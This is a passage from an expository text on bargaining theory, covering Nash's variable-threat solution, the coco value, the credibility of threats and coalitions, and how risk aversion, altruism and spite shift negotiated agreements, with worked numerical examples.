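The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give (6.5, 3.5) if a party can pay the other from its own funds, since utility is then transferable without limit. If the parties can only divide the 10 units, party 1 can gain at most 11 and party 2 at most 14, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives party 1 only 5.6. The rest of this example assumes unlimited payments.

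### Why the threat game has a value

Both parties in the harm example prefer an agreement to a breakdown, so the underlying game is not zero-sum. But every pair of threats leads to an agreement on the utility frontier, where one party can gain only if the other loses. Abreu and Pearce (2007) point out in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts* that this makes the choice of threats strictly competitive.

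It follows that all equilibria of the threat game give the same payoffs, unlike those of the demand game. Suppose that the threats (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Party 1 can't gain by switching from a to a′ when party 2 threatens b, so it gets at least as much from (a, b) as from (a′, b). Party 2 can't gain by switching from b′ to b when party 1 threatens a′. Since party 2's loss is party 1's gain, party 1 gets at least as much from (a′, b) as from (a′, b′). So the first equilibrium is at least as good for party 1 as the second. The same argument with the equilibria swapped shows that they are equally good.

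Nash also proved that an equilibrium always exists. The equilibrium threats may be lotteries over actions, but neither party needs to randomise over which threat to declare. A party that commits to its equilibrium threat gets at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the other party threatens.

### The formula for transferable utility

With transferable utility, we can work out the payoffs directly. Let σ be the largest total the parties can reach by agreement. If their threats lead to the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the surplus is σ − d₁ − d₂, and party 1 gets

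d₁ + (σ − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (σ + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Party 2 gets (σ − d₁ + d₂)/2. The parties' threats can't change σ, so party 1 wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and party 2 wants it to be as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game, with finitely many actions, has a value v. Party 1 can guarantee that the expected difference is at least v, and party 2 can guarantee that it is at most v. The final payoffs are therefore

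(σ + v)/2 for party 1 and (σ − v)/2 for party 2.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this formulation to the economist Lloyd Shapley. In the harm example, σ is 10. The difference is −1 − (−4) = 3 if party 1 threatens harm and 0 if it doesn't, so v is 3 and the payoffs are 6.5 and 3.5.

More generally, if carrying out a threat would reduce party 1's payoff by c and party 2's by h, making the threat raises party 1's payoff in the agreement by (h − c)/2. Party 1 therefore gains nothing from a threat that would hurt both parties equally, however severe it is. The target's payoff can also be negative. If party 1 could inflict a loss of 14 while losing 1 itself, the agreement would be (11.5, −1.5), and party 2 would be worse off than if it had never met party 1.

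If party 2 could also give up 1 to inflict a loss of 4, each party would want to threaten the other, whether or not the other made a threat. The threats would cancel out and leave the agreement at (5, 5), but the disagreement point would be (−5, −5), so both parties would lose more if the talks failed.

An advantage in threats is sometimes hard to see from the payoffs. Kohlberg and Neyman give this game, in which player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

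| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The solution divides the largest total, 3, into 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, even though the set of possible payoffs is symmetric and each player can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 0 and no more. Player 1 ends up 1 ahead of player 2 in both columns if it plays top and 1 behind if it plays bottom, so v is 1 and player 1 gets the larger share.

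### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same payoffs by splitting the game itself into two parts. For any pair of actions with payoffs a and b, they write

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

In the first part, the players always get the same payoff, so both want it to be as large as possible. The second part is zero-sum. Kalai and Kalai add the best common payoff, σ/2, to the value of the zero-sum part, which is v/2 for player 1 and −v/2 for player 2. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. In the harm example, each party gets 5 from the first part, and the second part transfers 1.5 from party 2 to party 1.

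In one of their examples, player 1 can either do nothing or give up $1 so that player 2 gets $3. The sacrifice produces the largest total, $2. Doing nothing leaves the players level, while the sacrifice would put player 1 $4 behind, so v is 0 and each player should end up with $1. To reach this outcome, player 1 makes the sacrifice and player 2 pays it $2. Threatening to withhold help gets player 1 only an equal share of the gain, whereas party 1 in the harm example gets more than an equal share because it can hurt party 2.

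Several earlier solutions to games with threats, by Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal, coincide with the coco value when utility is transferable. Kalai and Kalai recommend the coco value to arbitrators, or to players who want to settle a dispute themselves, but do not offer it as a description of what people do. They also extend it to players with private information, but only about facts that both can check later, such as the weather. Their method doesn't cover information the other player can't check, such as how much satisfaction someone gets from owning a work of art, so it doesn't solve the problem of parties that misreport their goals.

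### Threats when the frontier is curved

When the frontier bends, the difference d₁ − d₂ no longer measures how good a pair of threats is for party 1. Let s be the amount of utility party 2 loses for each unit party 1 gains in a small move along the frontier. If the frontier is smooth at the Nash solution (u₁, u₂), the solution satisfies

(u₂ − d₂)/(u₁ − d₁) = s.

A straight line from the disagreement point to the agreement rises with slope s, the same steepness at which the frontier falls at the agreement. Every disagreement point on this line leads to the same agreement. A point below the line leads to a better agreement for party 1, and a point above it to a better agreement for party 2. Threats are in equilibrium when neither party can move the disagreement point to its own side of the line by changing its threat. With transferable utility, s is always 1, and the equilibrium threats are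 those of the zero-sum game whose payoff is the difference between the two parties' payoffs.

At the Nash solution of the division example, s is about 1.15. If party 1 could make a threat that lowered its own disagreement utility by 0.1, the threat would need to lower party 2's by more than about 0.115 to win party 1 a larger share. On a straight frontier with s = 1, any reduction above 0.1 would be enough. The shape of the frontier depends on the parties' goals, so a change of goals can also change which threats are worth making.

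### When the talks may fail anyway

In Nash's game the parties always reach an agreement, so a threat never costs anything. Real talks can break down by accident or misunderstanding. Suppose that in the harm example they fail with probability p whether or not party 1 makes a threat, and that party 1 is bound to carry out any threat it has made. With the threat, party 1 expects 6.5(1 − p) − p. Without it, party 1 expects 5(1 − p). The threat pays only if

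1.5(1 − p) > p, or p < 0.6.

For a threat with cost c and harm h, the limit is (h − c)/(h + c). The limit is high in the harm example because the harm is four times the cost. If the talks fail one time in ten, the threat raises party 1's expected payoff by 1.25 and lowers party 2's by 1.75, so party 1 can profit from a threat that makes the parties poorer overall.

The limit falls if the threat itself causes the breakdown, for instance by angering party 2. If the talks would certainly succeed without a threat but would fail with probability q after one, party 1's expected payoff is 5 without the threat and 6.5 − 7.5q with it, so the threat benefits party 1 only if q is below 0.2. A milder threat may then be better. Suppose party 1 instead commits to inflict the harm with probability one half, and this also halves the chance of a breakdown. If q is 0.2, the full threat gains party 1 nothing,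 but the milder threat raises its expected payoff from 5 to 5.125.

These limits assume that party 2 makes the full concession that the Nash solution requires. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiments, the disagreement point had only about a fifth of the effect that the solution implies. If party 2 responded as weakly to a threat, party 1 would gain about 0.3 from it, and the threat would be worthwhile only if p were below about 0.23. People may respond differently to a deliberate threat than to a fallback an experimenter assigned.

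### Would party 1 carry out its threat?

Once the talks have failed, party 1 has no reason to carry out its threat, because doing so would leave it with −1 instead of 0. If party 2 expects party 1 to act in its own interest then, party 2 will treat the disagreement point as (0, 0) and hold out for 5. In a single encounter, party 1 therefore gains the 1.5 only if it can commit itself to the threat and convince party 2 that it has done so. For this reason, Harsanyi and Selten made commitment part of their definition of variable threats, in a passage that Kalai and Kalai quote.

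If the parties deal with each other over many periods, a party may take an action that lowers its own payoff now to protect its position later. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies this with a version of the alternating-offers game. Two players bargain over a surplus of 1 per period. After each rejected offer, they play a separate game that determines their payoffs for that period, and neither can commit to its actions in that game.

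In the first example, player 1 can take an action that lowers its own payoff by 0.2 for the period and gives player 2 0.6. If player 1 does this whenever player 2 rejects an offer, player 2 does better by rejecting some offers it would otherwise accept. Player 1 is willing to do this because player 2's next offer makes up for the loss. When the players are very patient, player 2 gets about 0.7 of the surplus in one equilibrium, and each player gets about half in another. In the second example, the action lowers player 1's payoff by 1.1 and gives player 2 only 0.9, so player 2 could not profitably compensate player 1, and the equal split is the only equilibrium outcome.

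A similar calculation shows what can happen in the harm example if the parties divide 10 units per period and party 1 can inflict the harm in any period without agreement. Suppose party 1 inflicts it whenever party 2 rejects an offer, but not when party 1 rejects one. If party 1 ever fails to do so, both parties expect it never to harm party 2 again, and they settle on roughly equal shares. With δ for a period's delay as before, let b be the amount party 1 asks for when it proposes. Party 1 will accept δb when party 2 proposes, so party 2 is just willing to accept party 1's proposal if

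10 − b = −4(1 − δ) + δ(10 − δb).

This gives b = 14/(1 + δ), which approaches 7 as the parties become more patient. A patient party 1 would rather lose 1 in one period than about 2 in every later period, so it has good reason to carry out the threat. It gets more than 6.5 because it never takes a loss to do harm after its own refusals. But the parties could also expect no harm, which is another equilibrium and gives each about 5. So repeated dealings can make the threat credible, but they don't determine whether party 1 will benefit from it.

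Commitment alone doesn't guarantee Nash's result either. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Bolt and Houba (1998) modelled the bargaining stage as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, with and without commitment to threats. Neither version reproduced the standard results without added assumptions, which Bolt and Houba take to be implicit in the usual analysis.

Abreu and Pearce get a sharper prediction by assuming a small probability that each party is stubborn. A stubborn party announces how much it wants and what it will do while it waits, and never changes its mind. An ordinary party can imitate a stubborn one. Each then waits for the other to give in, and the longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems that the party really is stubborn.

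Suppose, as in the previous calculation, that the parties in the harm example divide 10 units per period. Each party demands an amount, and the two demands total more than 10. While a party waits, it loses the difference between what the other is offering and its disagreement payoff. If both parties are equally patient and each has only a tiny chance of being stubborn, the party that loses more by waiting gives in almost at once.

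| Party 1's demand and action | Party 2's demand | Party 1's loss per period | Party 2's loss per period | Who gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5, no harm | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | party 1 |
| 6.5, harm | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | party 2 |
| 7, harm | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7 | party 1 |

Inflicting the harm therefore lets party 1 hold out for 6.5, but if party 1 asks for 7, party 2 can beat it by demanding 3.5. Abreu and Pearce prove that, as the chance of stubbornness shrinks, the expected payoffs converge to those of Nash's variable-threat game. An ordinary party has a reason to keep inflicting the harm while it waits, because stopping would reveal that it isn't stubborn. It could then do no better than accept the other party's offer.

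Their proof requires that the parties can sign enforceable contracts, and that each party's possible stubborn types include one that demands its Nash payoff and carries out its Nash threat. Without contracts, a wide range of outcomes is possible again. Abreu and Pearce's later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), develops Nash's suggestion for selecting an equilibrium in his original two-stage game. It then applies similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they consider enforcing threats much less problematic than in Nash's setting.

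Nash's solution is therefore most plausible when the parties have a continuing relationship, can sign binding contracts and may have a reputation for stubbornness to protect, and much less plausible when they are strangers who meet once and cannot commit themselves.

### More than two parties

With three or more parties, groups can make threats as well as individuals. Kalai and Kalai consider only two players because the minimax value exists only for two opposing sides. Kohlberg and Neyman instead treat each group and everyone outside it as two sides in a zero-sum game of payoff differences. To find a player's payoff, they average the values of these games over the groups of each size that include the player, then average the results across sizes. With two players, this gives (σ + v)/2 for player 1, as before. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* also describes a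 game in which every set of players chooses a joint threat.

Under Kohlberg and Neyman's rule, the power to block an agreement is more valuable when the agreement affects more people. Suppose one player's approval is needed for every player, including itself, to get 1. With two players, the approver would lose as much as the other player by refusing, so each gets 1. With four players, the approver gets 1.5 and the others get about 0.83 each. If the approver also faced a penalty for refusing, its payoff would fall from 1.5 by a quarter of the penalty, but not below 1.

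The rule assumes that everyone ends up in an efficient agreement. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail when groups are free to leave. Its version of the Nash solution still subtracts each individual's disagreement payoff before multiplying the gains, but treats a group's threat to leave as a constraint on the agreement. This constraint matters only if the group's members could otherwise do better by leaving.

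In one example, three countries negotiate over pollution control. Each country's benefit equals the total amount of control, z₁ + z₂ + z₃, and a country that contributes z pays z³/3 if all three have the same technology. If each acts alone, it contributes 1 and gets a net benefit of about 2.67. If all three cooperate, each contributes about 1.73 and gets a net benefit of about 3.46.

But if one country leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating than by acting alone. They each contribute about 1.41 and get about 2.89. The country that left contributes only 1 and gets about 3.50, which is more than its equal share of the full agreement. An unequal division could persuade one country to stay, but all three can make the same threat, and keeping all three would take about 10.49 when full cooperation yields only 10.39. So the efficient agreement breaks down, and total payoffs fall to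 about 9.27.

The country that leaves doesn't need to commit to anything, since it gains by leaving as long as the other two stay together. In Vohra and Ray's theory, two parties never face this problem, because a party that leaves has no remaining group whose cooperation it can exploit. Two parties therefore reach an efficient bargain even if the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma.

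## How a changed utility function moves the agreement when the disagreement point is fixed

A party's goals can change the agreement even if they don't affect what happens when the talks fail. To isolate this effect, suppose that what each party gets after a breakdown doesn't depend on its goals. In the division example, neither party gets any of the good if the talks fail.

Economists have mostly studied changes in the curvature of the utility function. The best-known result is that a party gets a smaller share if it becomes more risk-averse. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved this in 1981 for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Volij and Winter count it among the most frequently quoted results in the field in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002).

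### Why a more risk-averse party gets less

With both disagreement utilities at 0, the Nash solution maximises u₁(x) · u₂(1 − x), or equivalently the sum of the logarithms of the two utilities. Setting the slope of that sum to zero gives

u₁′(x)/u₁(x) = u₂′(1 − x)/u₂(1 − x),

where u′ is the slope of a party's utility in its own share. As party 1's share grows, the left side falls, because u₁ rises and its slope doesn't. The right side rises, because party 2's share is shrinking. The two sides are therefore equal at only one share.

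Now suppose party 1 becomes more risk-averse. Its new utility function is v = φ(u₁), where φ is increasing and concave, and we can choose the zero of utility so that φ(0) = 0. The new left side is

v′/v = φ′(u₁) · u₁′/φ(u₁).

A concave curve flattens, so its slope at a point t, φ′(t), is no greater than its average slope from 0 to t, φ(t)/t. So φ′(u₁)/φ(u₁) is at most 1/u₁, and v′/v is at most u₁′/u₁ at every share. The left side has fallen and the right side hasn't changed, so the two sides are now equal at a smaller share for party 1.

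The ratio u′/u also measures how much risk a party would take for a larger share. To add 0.01 to its share, a party would accept at most about a 0.01 × u′/u chance of losing the deal. With a share of one half, a party with utility x would accept a 2% chance of losing everything, but a party with utility √x would accept only 1%. At the Nash solution, both parties would accept the same maximum risk for the same small gain. Li, Sun and colleagues explain the result in the same way in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*: a more risk-averse bargainer is more anxious to avoid disagreement and gives up more to secure a deal.

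The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is shorter. We can scale party 1's utility so that the whole unit is worth 1. A more concave function then lies above the old one at every share between 0 and 1, so party 1 reaches any given fraction of its largest possible gain with a smaller share. Since the rule gives both parties the same fraction, party 1 gets less of the unit.

In the division example, we can vary the curvature of party 1's utility by setting it to xᵃ. The Nash condition becomes a/x = 1/(1 − x), so party 1's share is a/(1 + a). The Kalai–Smorodinsky share solves xᵃ = 1 − x.

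| a | Certain share as good as an even chance of the whole unit | Nash share | Kalai–Smorodinsky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.38 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 0.28 |

Party 2 gains everything party 1 loses, although nothing about party 2 has changed. So a party would like others to think it is less risk-averse than it really is.

Party 1 gains nothing more by becoming fond of risk. If a is above 1, lotteries for the whole unit are better than any certain division, and the Nash solution against a risk-neutral party 2 is a coin toss for the whole unit. This holds however high a is, because all these functions have the same values at 0 and 1.

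### Which risks matter

The theorem compares a party with one that is more averse to every risk. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that the conclusion can fail if the comparison leaves out even a few of the worst outcomes. Suppose party 1's utility is √x − 0.224 for shares above a fifth, and below that a straight line down to 0. Between lotteries over shares of at least a fifth, this party makes the same choices as one with utility √x. But its Nash share is 0.43 instead of 0.33, because it would lose less utility if the talks failed.

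Rausser and Simon prove that one party can be more risk-averse than another about all lotteries except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still get more against every opponent than the other would. This holds under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. So we can't tell how a party would fare in bargaining if we measure its risk aversion only from its choices between lotteries over good outcomes.

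A change in curvature that affects only shares above the agreed one does not change the Nash solution. If party 1 stopped caring about anything beyond half of the unit, its Nash share would stay the same but its Kalai–Smorodinsky share would fall, just as they would under the legal cap on its share.

### When risk aversion is an advantage

So far, the agreement has been riskless and disagreement has been the worst outcome. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that are gambles and may leave a party worse off than disagreement would. The more risk-averse such a party is, the better the terms it needs to agree.

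To see how this works, suppose that the parties bargain over chances of winning a prize. If they agree, party 1 gets $16 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and party 2 gets $16 with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. If they fail to agree, each gets $4 for certain. We scale each party's utility so that $0 is worth 0 and $16 is worth 1, and write d₁ and d₂ for the utilities of the certain $4. The Nash solution maximises (p − d₁)(1 − p − d₂), which gives

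p = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

The certain $4 is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral party and 0.5 to a risk-averse party with utility √m for m dollars. Two risk-neutral parties therefore get equal chances of the prize. If party 1 is risk-averse instead, its chance rises to 62.5% and party 2's falls to 37.5%.

The result reverses if we swap the two lower amounts, so that the loser of the draw gets $4 and both parties get nothing if they disagree. If we scale each party's utility so that $4 is worth 0 and $16 is worth 1, disagreement is worth −1/3 to a risk-neutral party and −1 to a party with utility √m. The same formula then gives the risk-averse party only a one-in-six chance of the larger prize. If a party gets the same amount from losing the draw as from disagreement, risk aversion has no effect, as with an indivisible object.

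Li and colleagues extend this reasoning to cases where disagreement is risky too, using a family of utility functions for which the total value of a risky income, measured in certain money, doesn't depend on how the parties divide it. Greater risk aversion weakens a bargainer, which benefits the opponent. It also changes the surplus from an agreement, because it lowers the value the bargainer places on a risky deal and on a risky fallback. In their example with normally distributed incomes and two equally risk-averse bargainers, a small rise in one bargainer's risk aversion always benefits the other if the variance of the first bargainer's fallback is more than a quarter of the variance of the joint income. If the fallback is safe and the joint income is very risky, the rise can hurt the other bargainer. Insurance is the clearest case of a risky fallback. A client who fails to get insurance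 keeps the whole risk, so an insurer does better when the client is more risk-averse.

Private information can also overturn the usual result. Osborne found that in a simple bargaining game where the parties are unsure about each other, one party's greater risk aversion may hurt the opponent. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* derives a similar exception without private information, for alternating offers between parties who discount the future and have utility functions from a certain broad class.

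Volij and Winter make the more basic objection that the Nash solution involves no risk when two risk-averse parties divide a sum of money, so it is unclear why their attitudes to risk should affect it. Nash's model doesn't include any probability of a breakdown, so it doesn't support the usual explanation that the parties fear one. Also, under expected utility theory, the same utility curve expresses both how much a party dislikes risk and how quickly extra money loses its value to that party.

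The economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice separates a party's attitude to risk from its attitude to money. A party values money in proportion to the amount but distorts probabilities. It might, for instance, treat a chance p of winning the unit as worth p² units for certain. An even chance of the whole unit is then worth a quarter for certain, as it is to a party with utility √x. But Volij and Winter prove that under the dual theory, the risk aversion of two risk-averse parties has no effect on how the Nash solution divides money between them. Against a risk-neutral opponent, the party that distorts probabilities would get half, whereas the party with utility √x would get a third. If both parties love risk, a party that becomes more risk-loving gets less, the opposite of what one might expect from the standard theorem.

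So a single observed choice between a gamble and a certain amount is consistent with two different predictions about bargaining. The difference may matter less if the talks can really collapse. Volij and Winter find that the dual theory gives very different results in a game with a chance of breakdown after each refusal. This may be because a party that values a chance p at p² would treat a 99% chance that the talks continue as about 98%, so it would concede more to avoid a refusal.

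### Experiments on risk aversion in bargaining

*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985; published in a journal in 1988) tested both the rule and the exception. *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes the design. Participants first made risky choices, such as one between $5 for certain and a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. Relatively risk-averse participants then bargained with less risk-averse ones over chances of winning a large prize instead of a small one. In one game, the payoff from disagreement was higher than the small prize, and in the other it was lower. The Nash solution predicts that the more risk-averse players will get better terms in the first game than in the second. Both games paired the same kinds of people, so a general difference in bargaining skill could not produce this pattern.

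The results agreed with the prediction, but the effect was modest. Roth reports that it was smaller than the effect focal points (agreements that stand out to both sides) had in earlier experiments. He adds that larger prizes might make risk aversion more important.

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) estimates the size of this effect. In the experiment, 48 students in Maastricht bargained for ten rounds of up to four minutes each over a sum that averaged €20. If they agreed, one player received a fixed payment and the other, the residual claimant, kept whatever was left. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The sum was sometimes certain and sometimes a lottery, the riskiest being an even chance of €12 or €28. Embrey and colleagues then estimated the curvature of each student's utility function from choices between lotteries and certain amounts.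 Their measure ρ corresponds to 1 − a in the table above, so it is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.5 for someone with utility √x.

On average, a rise in ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowered the fixed payment by about €1 when the recipient became more risk-averse, and raised it by about €0.50 when the residual claimant did. Both effects have the predicted sign. But with a riskless €20 and a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution predicts that the recipient's share will fall from €10 to €6.67, more than three times the estimated effect. Nearly all agreements over a riskless €20 were equal splits, so the estimates must largely reflect what happened when the sum was risky. The estimates are also less precise than one might expect from 195 agreements, because they come from only four separate groups of students.

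Exposure to risk helped the residual claimants. Among pairs that agreed, the average fixed payment fell from €10.16 when the sum was certain to €8.80 when it was riskiest, although the share of talks that failed rose from 4% to 19%. The less risk-averse claimants benefited most from bargaining over a risky sum, whereas in theory the more risk-averse ones should have. Embrey and colleagues suggest that the other side, unable to see how much a claimant disliked risk, may have given every claimant enough to compensate an average one. If so, the parties lacked the full information about each other's goals that Nash assumed.

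### Doubling one party's utility

The egalitarian solution and the utilitarian sum also respond to a change of units, even though the parties' goals stay the same. If we double party 2's utility in the division example, from 1 − x to 2(1 − x), party 1's share changes as follows:

| Party 2's utility | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1/4 |
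| 2(1 − x) | 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1/16 |

The egalitarian solution now solves √x = 2(1 − x). Party 2 appears to gain twice as much from any share, so it needs less of the good to match party 1's gain. The utilitarian solution instead gives party 2 more of the good, because each piece now appears to add more to the total when party 2 receives it. Party 2 therefore does better if an egalitarian arbitrator thinks it gains little, or if a utilitarian one thinks it gains a lot.

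The choice of units can even determine whether risk aversion is a disadvantage under the egalitarian solution. Suppose party 1 starts with a share of a half, and its utility function then changes from x to one with the curvature of √x. Its share falls to 0.38 if we write the new function as √x, but rises to 0.61 if we write it as ½√x. Unless an arbitrator has independent evidence about how much each party's gains are worth, neither rule determines how a change of goals will move the agreement.

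Rules that ignore units also have a drawback. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, such a rule would have divided the hens equally even when one side's hens laid twice as many eggs. Volij and Winter give a similar example with poker chips. They point out that the usual argument for ignoring units doesn't cover such cases, because the change affects how much money a party gets, not how we describe its preferences.

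People do seem to take such differences into account. Roth and several colleagues ran experiments in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize, so changing the size of a prize only changed the units of that player's utility. Players who knew only their own prize mostly agreed on 50 tickets each. In a later experiment, one player could win $20 and the other $5. When the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts, the agreements clustered around two divisions: 50 tickets each, and 20 for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player, which equalises their expected winnings. Roth and his colleagues did not find the same effect when they stated the prizes in an artificial commodity instead of money. So the players compared gains in money, which both sides could recognise as a reasonable basis for a claim, but not in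 just any units.

### Changing the weight on one issue

When the parties bargain over more than one good, a change in the relative weights a party puts on those goods can determine whether they trade at all. Suppose party 1 owns a forest and party 2 owns a lake. They can exchange any fraction of either but have no money, and each keeps what it owns if the talks fail. Party 1 values the whole forest at 6. Party 2 values the whole forest at 8 and the whole lake at 4. The value of a fraction is proportional to its size.

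Let w be party 1's value for the lake. If party 1 gives up a fraction g of the forest for a fraction l of the lake, party 1 gains wl − 6g and party 2 gains 8g − 4l. Party 1's gain is positive only if l is more than 6g/w, and party 2's only if l is less than 2g, so both can gain only if w is above 3. When it is, the Nash solution gives party 1 the entire lake, and party 1 gives up the fraction (w + 3)/12 of the forest, or all of it if w is 9 or more.

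| Party 1's value for the lake | Forest given up | Party 1's gain | Party 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | three quarters | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | all | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | all | 6 | 4 |

If party 1's value for the lake rises from 6 to 12, it gives up the rest of the forest for the same lake. It gains 6 by its new goal but nothing by its original goal. Had its goal not changed, it would have gained 1.5.

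In this example, party 2 never loses when party 1 wants the lake more, but a party's stronger desire for something can hurt its opponent if it makes their priorities more alike. Suppose that nobody owns the forest or the lake yet, and that both parties get nothing if they fail to agree. If party 1 values each at 6, the Nash solution gives it the lake and gives party 2 the forest, which party 2 values at 8. If party 1 comes to value the forest at 12, both parties value the forest twice as much as the lake, so no swap would benefit both. The Nash solution then gives each party half of its largest possible gain, and party 2's utility drops from 8 to 6.

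If party 1 already owns the forest and comes to value it more, the change alters what party 1 wants from a deal and also raises its disagreement utility, because party 1 keeps the forest if the talks fail.

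## How a changed utility function alters threats and their value

When the parties choose their own threats, a party's utility function affects the outcome in three ways. It helps shape the utility frontier by determining how much the party values each agreement. It determines how bad a given breakdown would be for the party, and so where the disagreement point lies. It also influences which threats both parties make, since each chooses its threat based on how it would affect the agreement.

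In the harm example, party 1's threat to pay 1 and inflict a loss of 4 on party 2 moves the agreement from (5, 5) to (6.5, 3.5) when both parties care only about their own money. Suppose party 1 would inflict this loss by damaging party 2's boat.

### When the target values the boat more or less

Let h be the amount of money that party 2 would regard as equivalent to the damage. A change in h doesn't affect the frontier, because party 1 leaves the boat alone if the parties agree. It only moves the disagreement point, which is (−1, −h) if party 1 makes the threat. Since a threat adds half the difference between its harm and its cost to party 1's payoff, party 1 gets

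5 + (h − 1)/2 = 4.5 + h/2.

| Value of the damage to party 2 | Party 1's money with the threat | Does party 1 threaten? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.75 | no | (5, 5) |
| 1 | 5 | indifferent | (5, 5) |
| 4 | 6.5 | yes | (6.5, 3.5) |
| 8 | 8.5 | yes | (8.5, 1.5) |

Each extra unit of harm moves half a unit of money from party 2 to party 1. At h = 0.5, carrying out the threat would hurt party 1 more than party 2, so party 1 doesn't make it.

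Only the value of the boat relative to money matters, since caring twice as much about both would merely rescale party 2's utility.

If h is above 11, party 2 ends up with less than 0, its payoff without talks. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives another two-player game in which the Nash solution with threats leaves a player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium.

Outsiders can also change how much carrying out a threat harms the threatener relative to the target, for instance by punishing people who carry out threats. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The regulator's power to refuse is worth about a quarter of the total output to the regulator. If refusing brings an expected penalty of half the lost output, the value of that power falls to about a sixteenth of the total output.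 With only two parties, the same penalty would halve the gain from a threat that otherwise wouldn't harm the threatener.

### When the threatener cares about the target

A threatener's own goals can have a similar effect to a fine. Suppose party 1's utility is m₁ + αm₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the two parties' money and m₂ counts the damage to the boat as a loss of 4. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, calls a player altruistic if α is positive, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is negative. α lies between −1 and 1, so nobody cares more about an opponent than about themselves. It is meaningful only if both players' utilities are in comparable units, here money.

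If party 1 makes the threat and the talks fail, its utility is −1 − 4α. If the parties instead agree that party 1 gets x, its gain over disagreement is (1 − α)x + 1 + 14α, and party 2's gain is 14 − x. A unit of money that passes from party 2 to party 1 costs party 2 one unit of utility and gives party 1 only 1 − α. The product of the gains is therefore largest when party 1's gain is 1 − α times party 2's, which gives

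x = (13 − 28α)/(2(1 − α)).

Without the threat, the same method gives x = (5 − 10α)/(1 − α).

| Party 1's weight α | Party 1's money without the threat | Party 1's money with the threat | Added by the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5.83 | 7.75 | 1.92 |
| 0 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.625 | 0.875 |
| 3/8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A weight of −0.2 on party 2's payoff brings party 1 an extra 1.25, two thirds of which it would get even without the threat. A spiteful party gets less utility from any agreement because it dislikes what the other party receives, and the Nash solution gives it more money to offset this. The other third arises because carrying out the threat now reduces party 1's utility by less. Party 1 still pays 1 to carry it out, but gets satisfaction worth 0.8 from party 2's loss.

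We can fit these results into the rule that the harm must exceed the cost by converting party 1's cost into transferred money. Carrying out a threat with cost c and harm h lowers party 1's utility by c + αh, and each unit it receives from party 2 raises its utility by 1 − α. The cost is therefore equivalent to (c + αh)/(1 − α) units of transferred money, and the threat pays only if h is larger than that, or

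α < (1 − c/h)/2.

In the harm example, the limit on α is 3/8. At α = 1/2, party 1 dislikes party 2 losing a unit as much as it likes taking a unit from party 2, so even a threat that would do party 1 no harm no longer benefits it. With α = −0.2, party 1 would make threats that harm it up to 1.4 times as much as they harm party 2.

Altruism clearly hurts party 1 here. With a weight of 0.2, it makes the threat and still gets only 4.625, which is less than a selfish party 1 would get without making one. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruism often makes people exploitable, and that family members may respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. They add that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals.

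Under the linear formula with a weight below 1, party 1 always prefers another unit for itself, so every division of the money stays efficient. A nonlinear utility function can remove some divisions from the frontier. Suppose party 1 got utility √x + ½√(1 − x) from a share x of one unit. Its utility would be highest at a share of 0.8, and it would rather give away anything beyond that. Shares above 0.8 would no longer be on the frontier, because both parties would prefer a smaller one.

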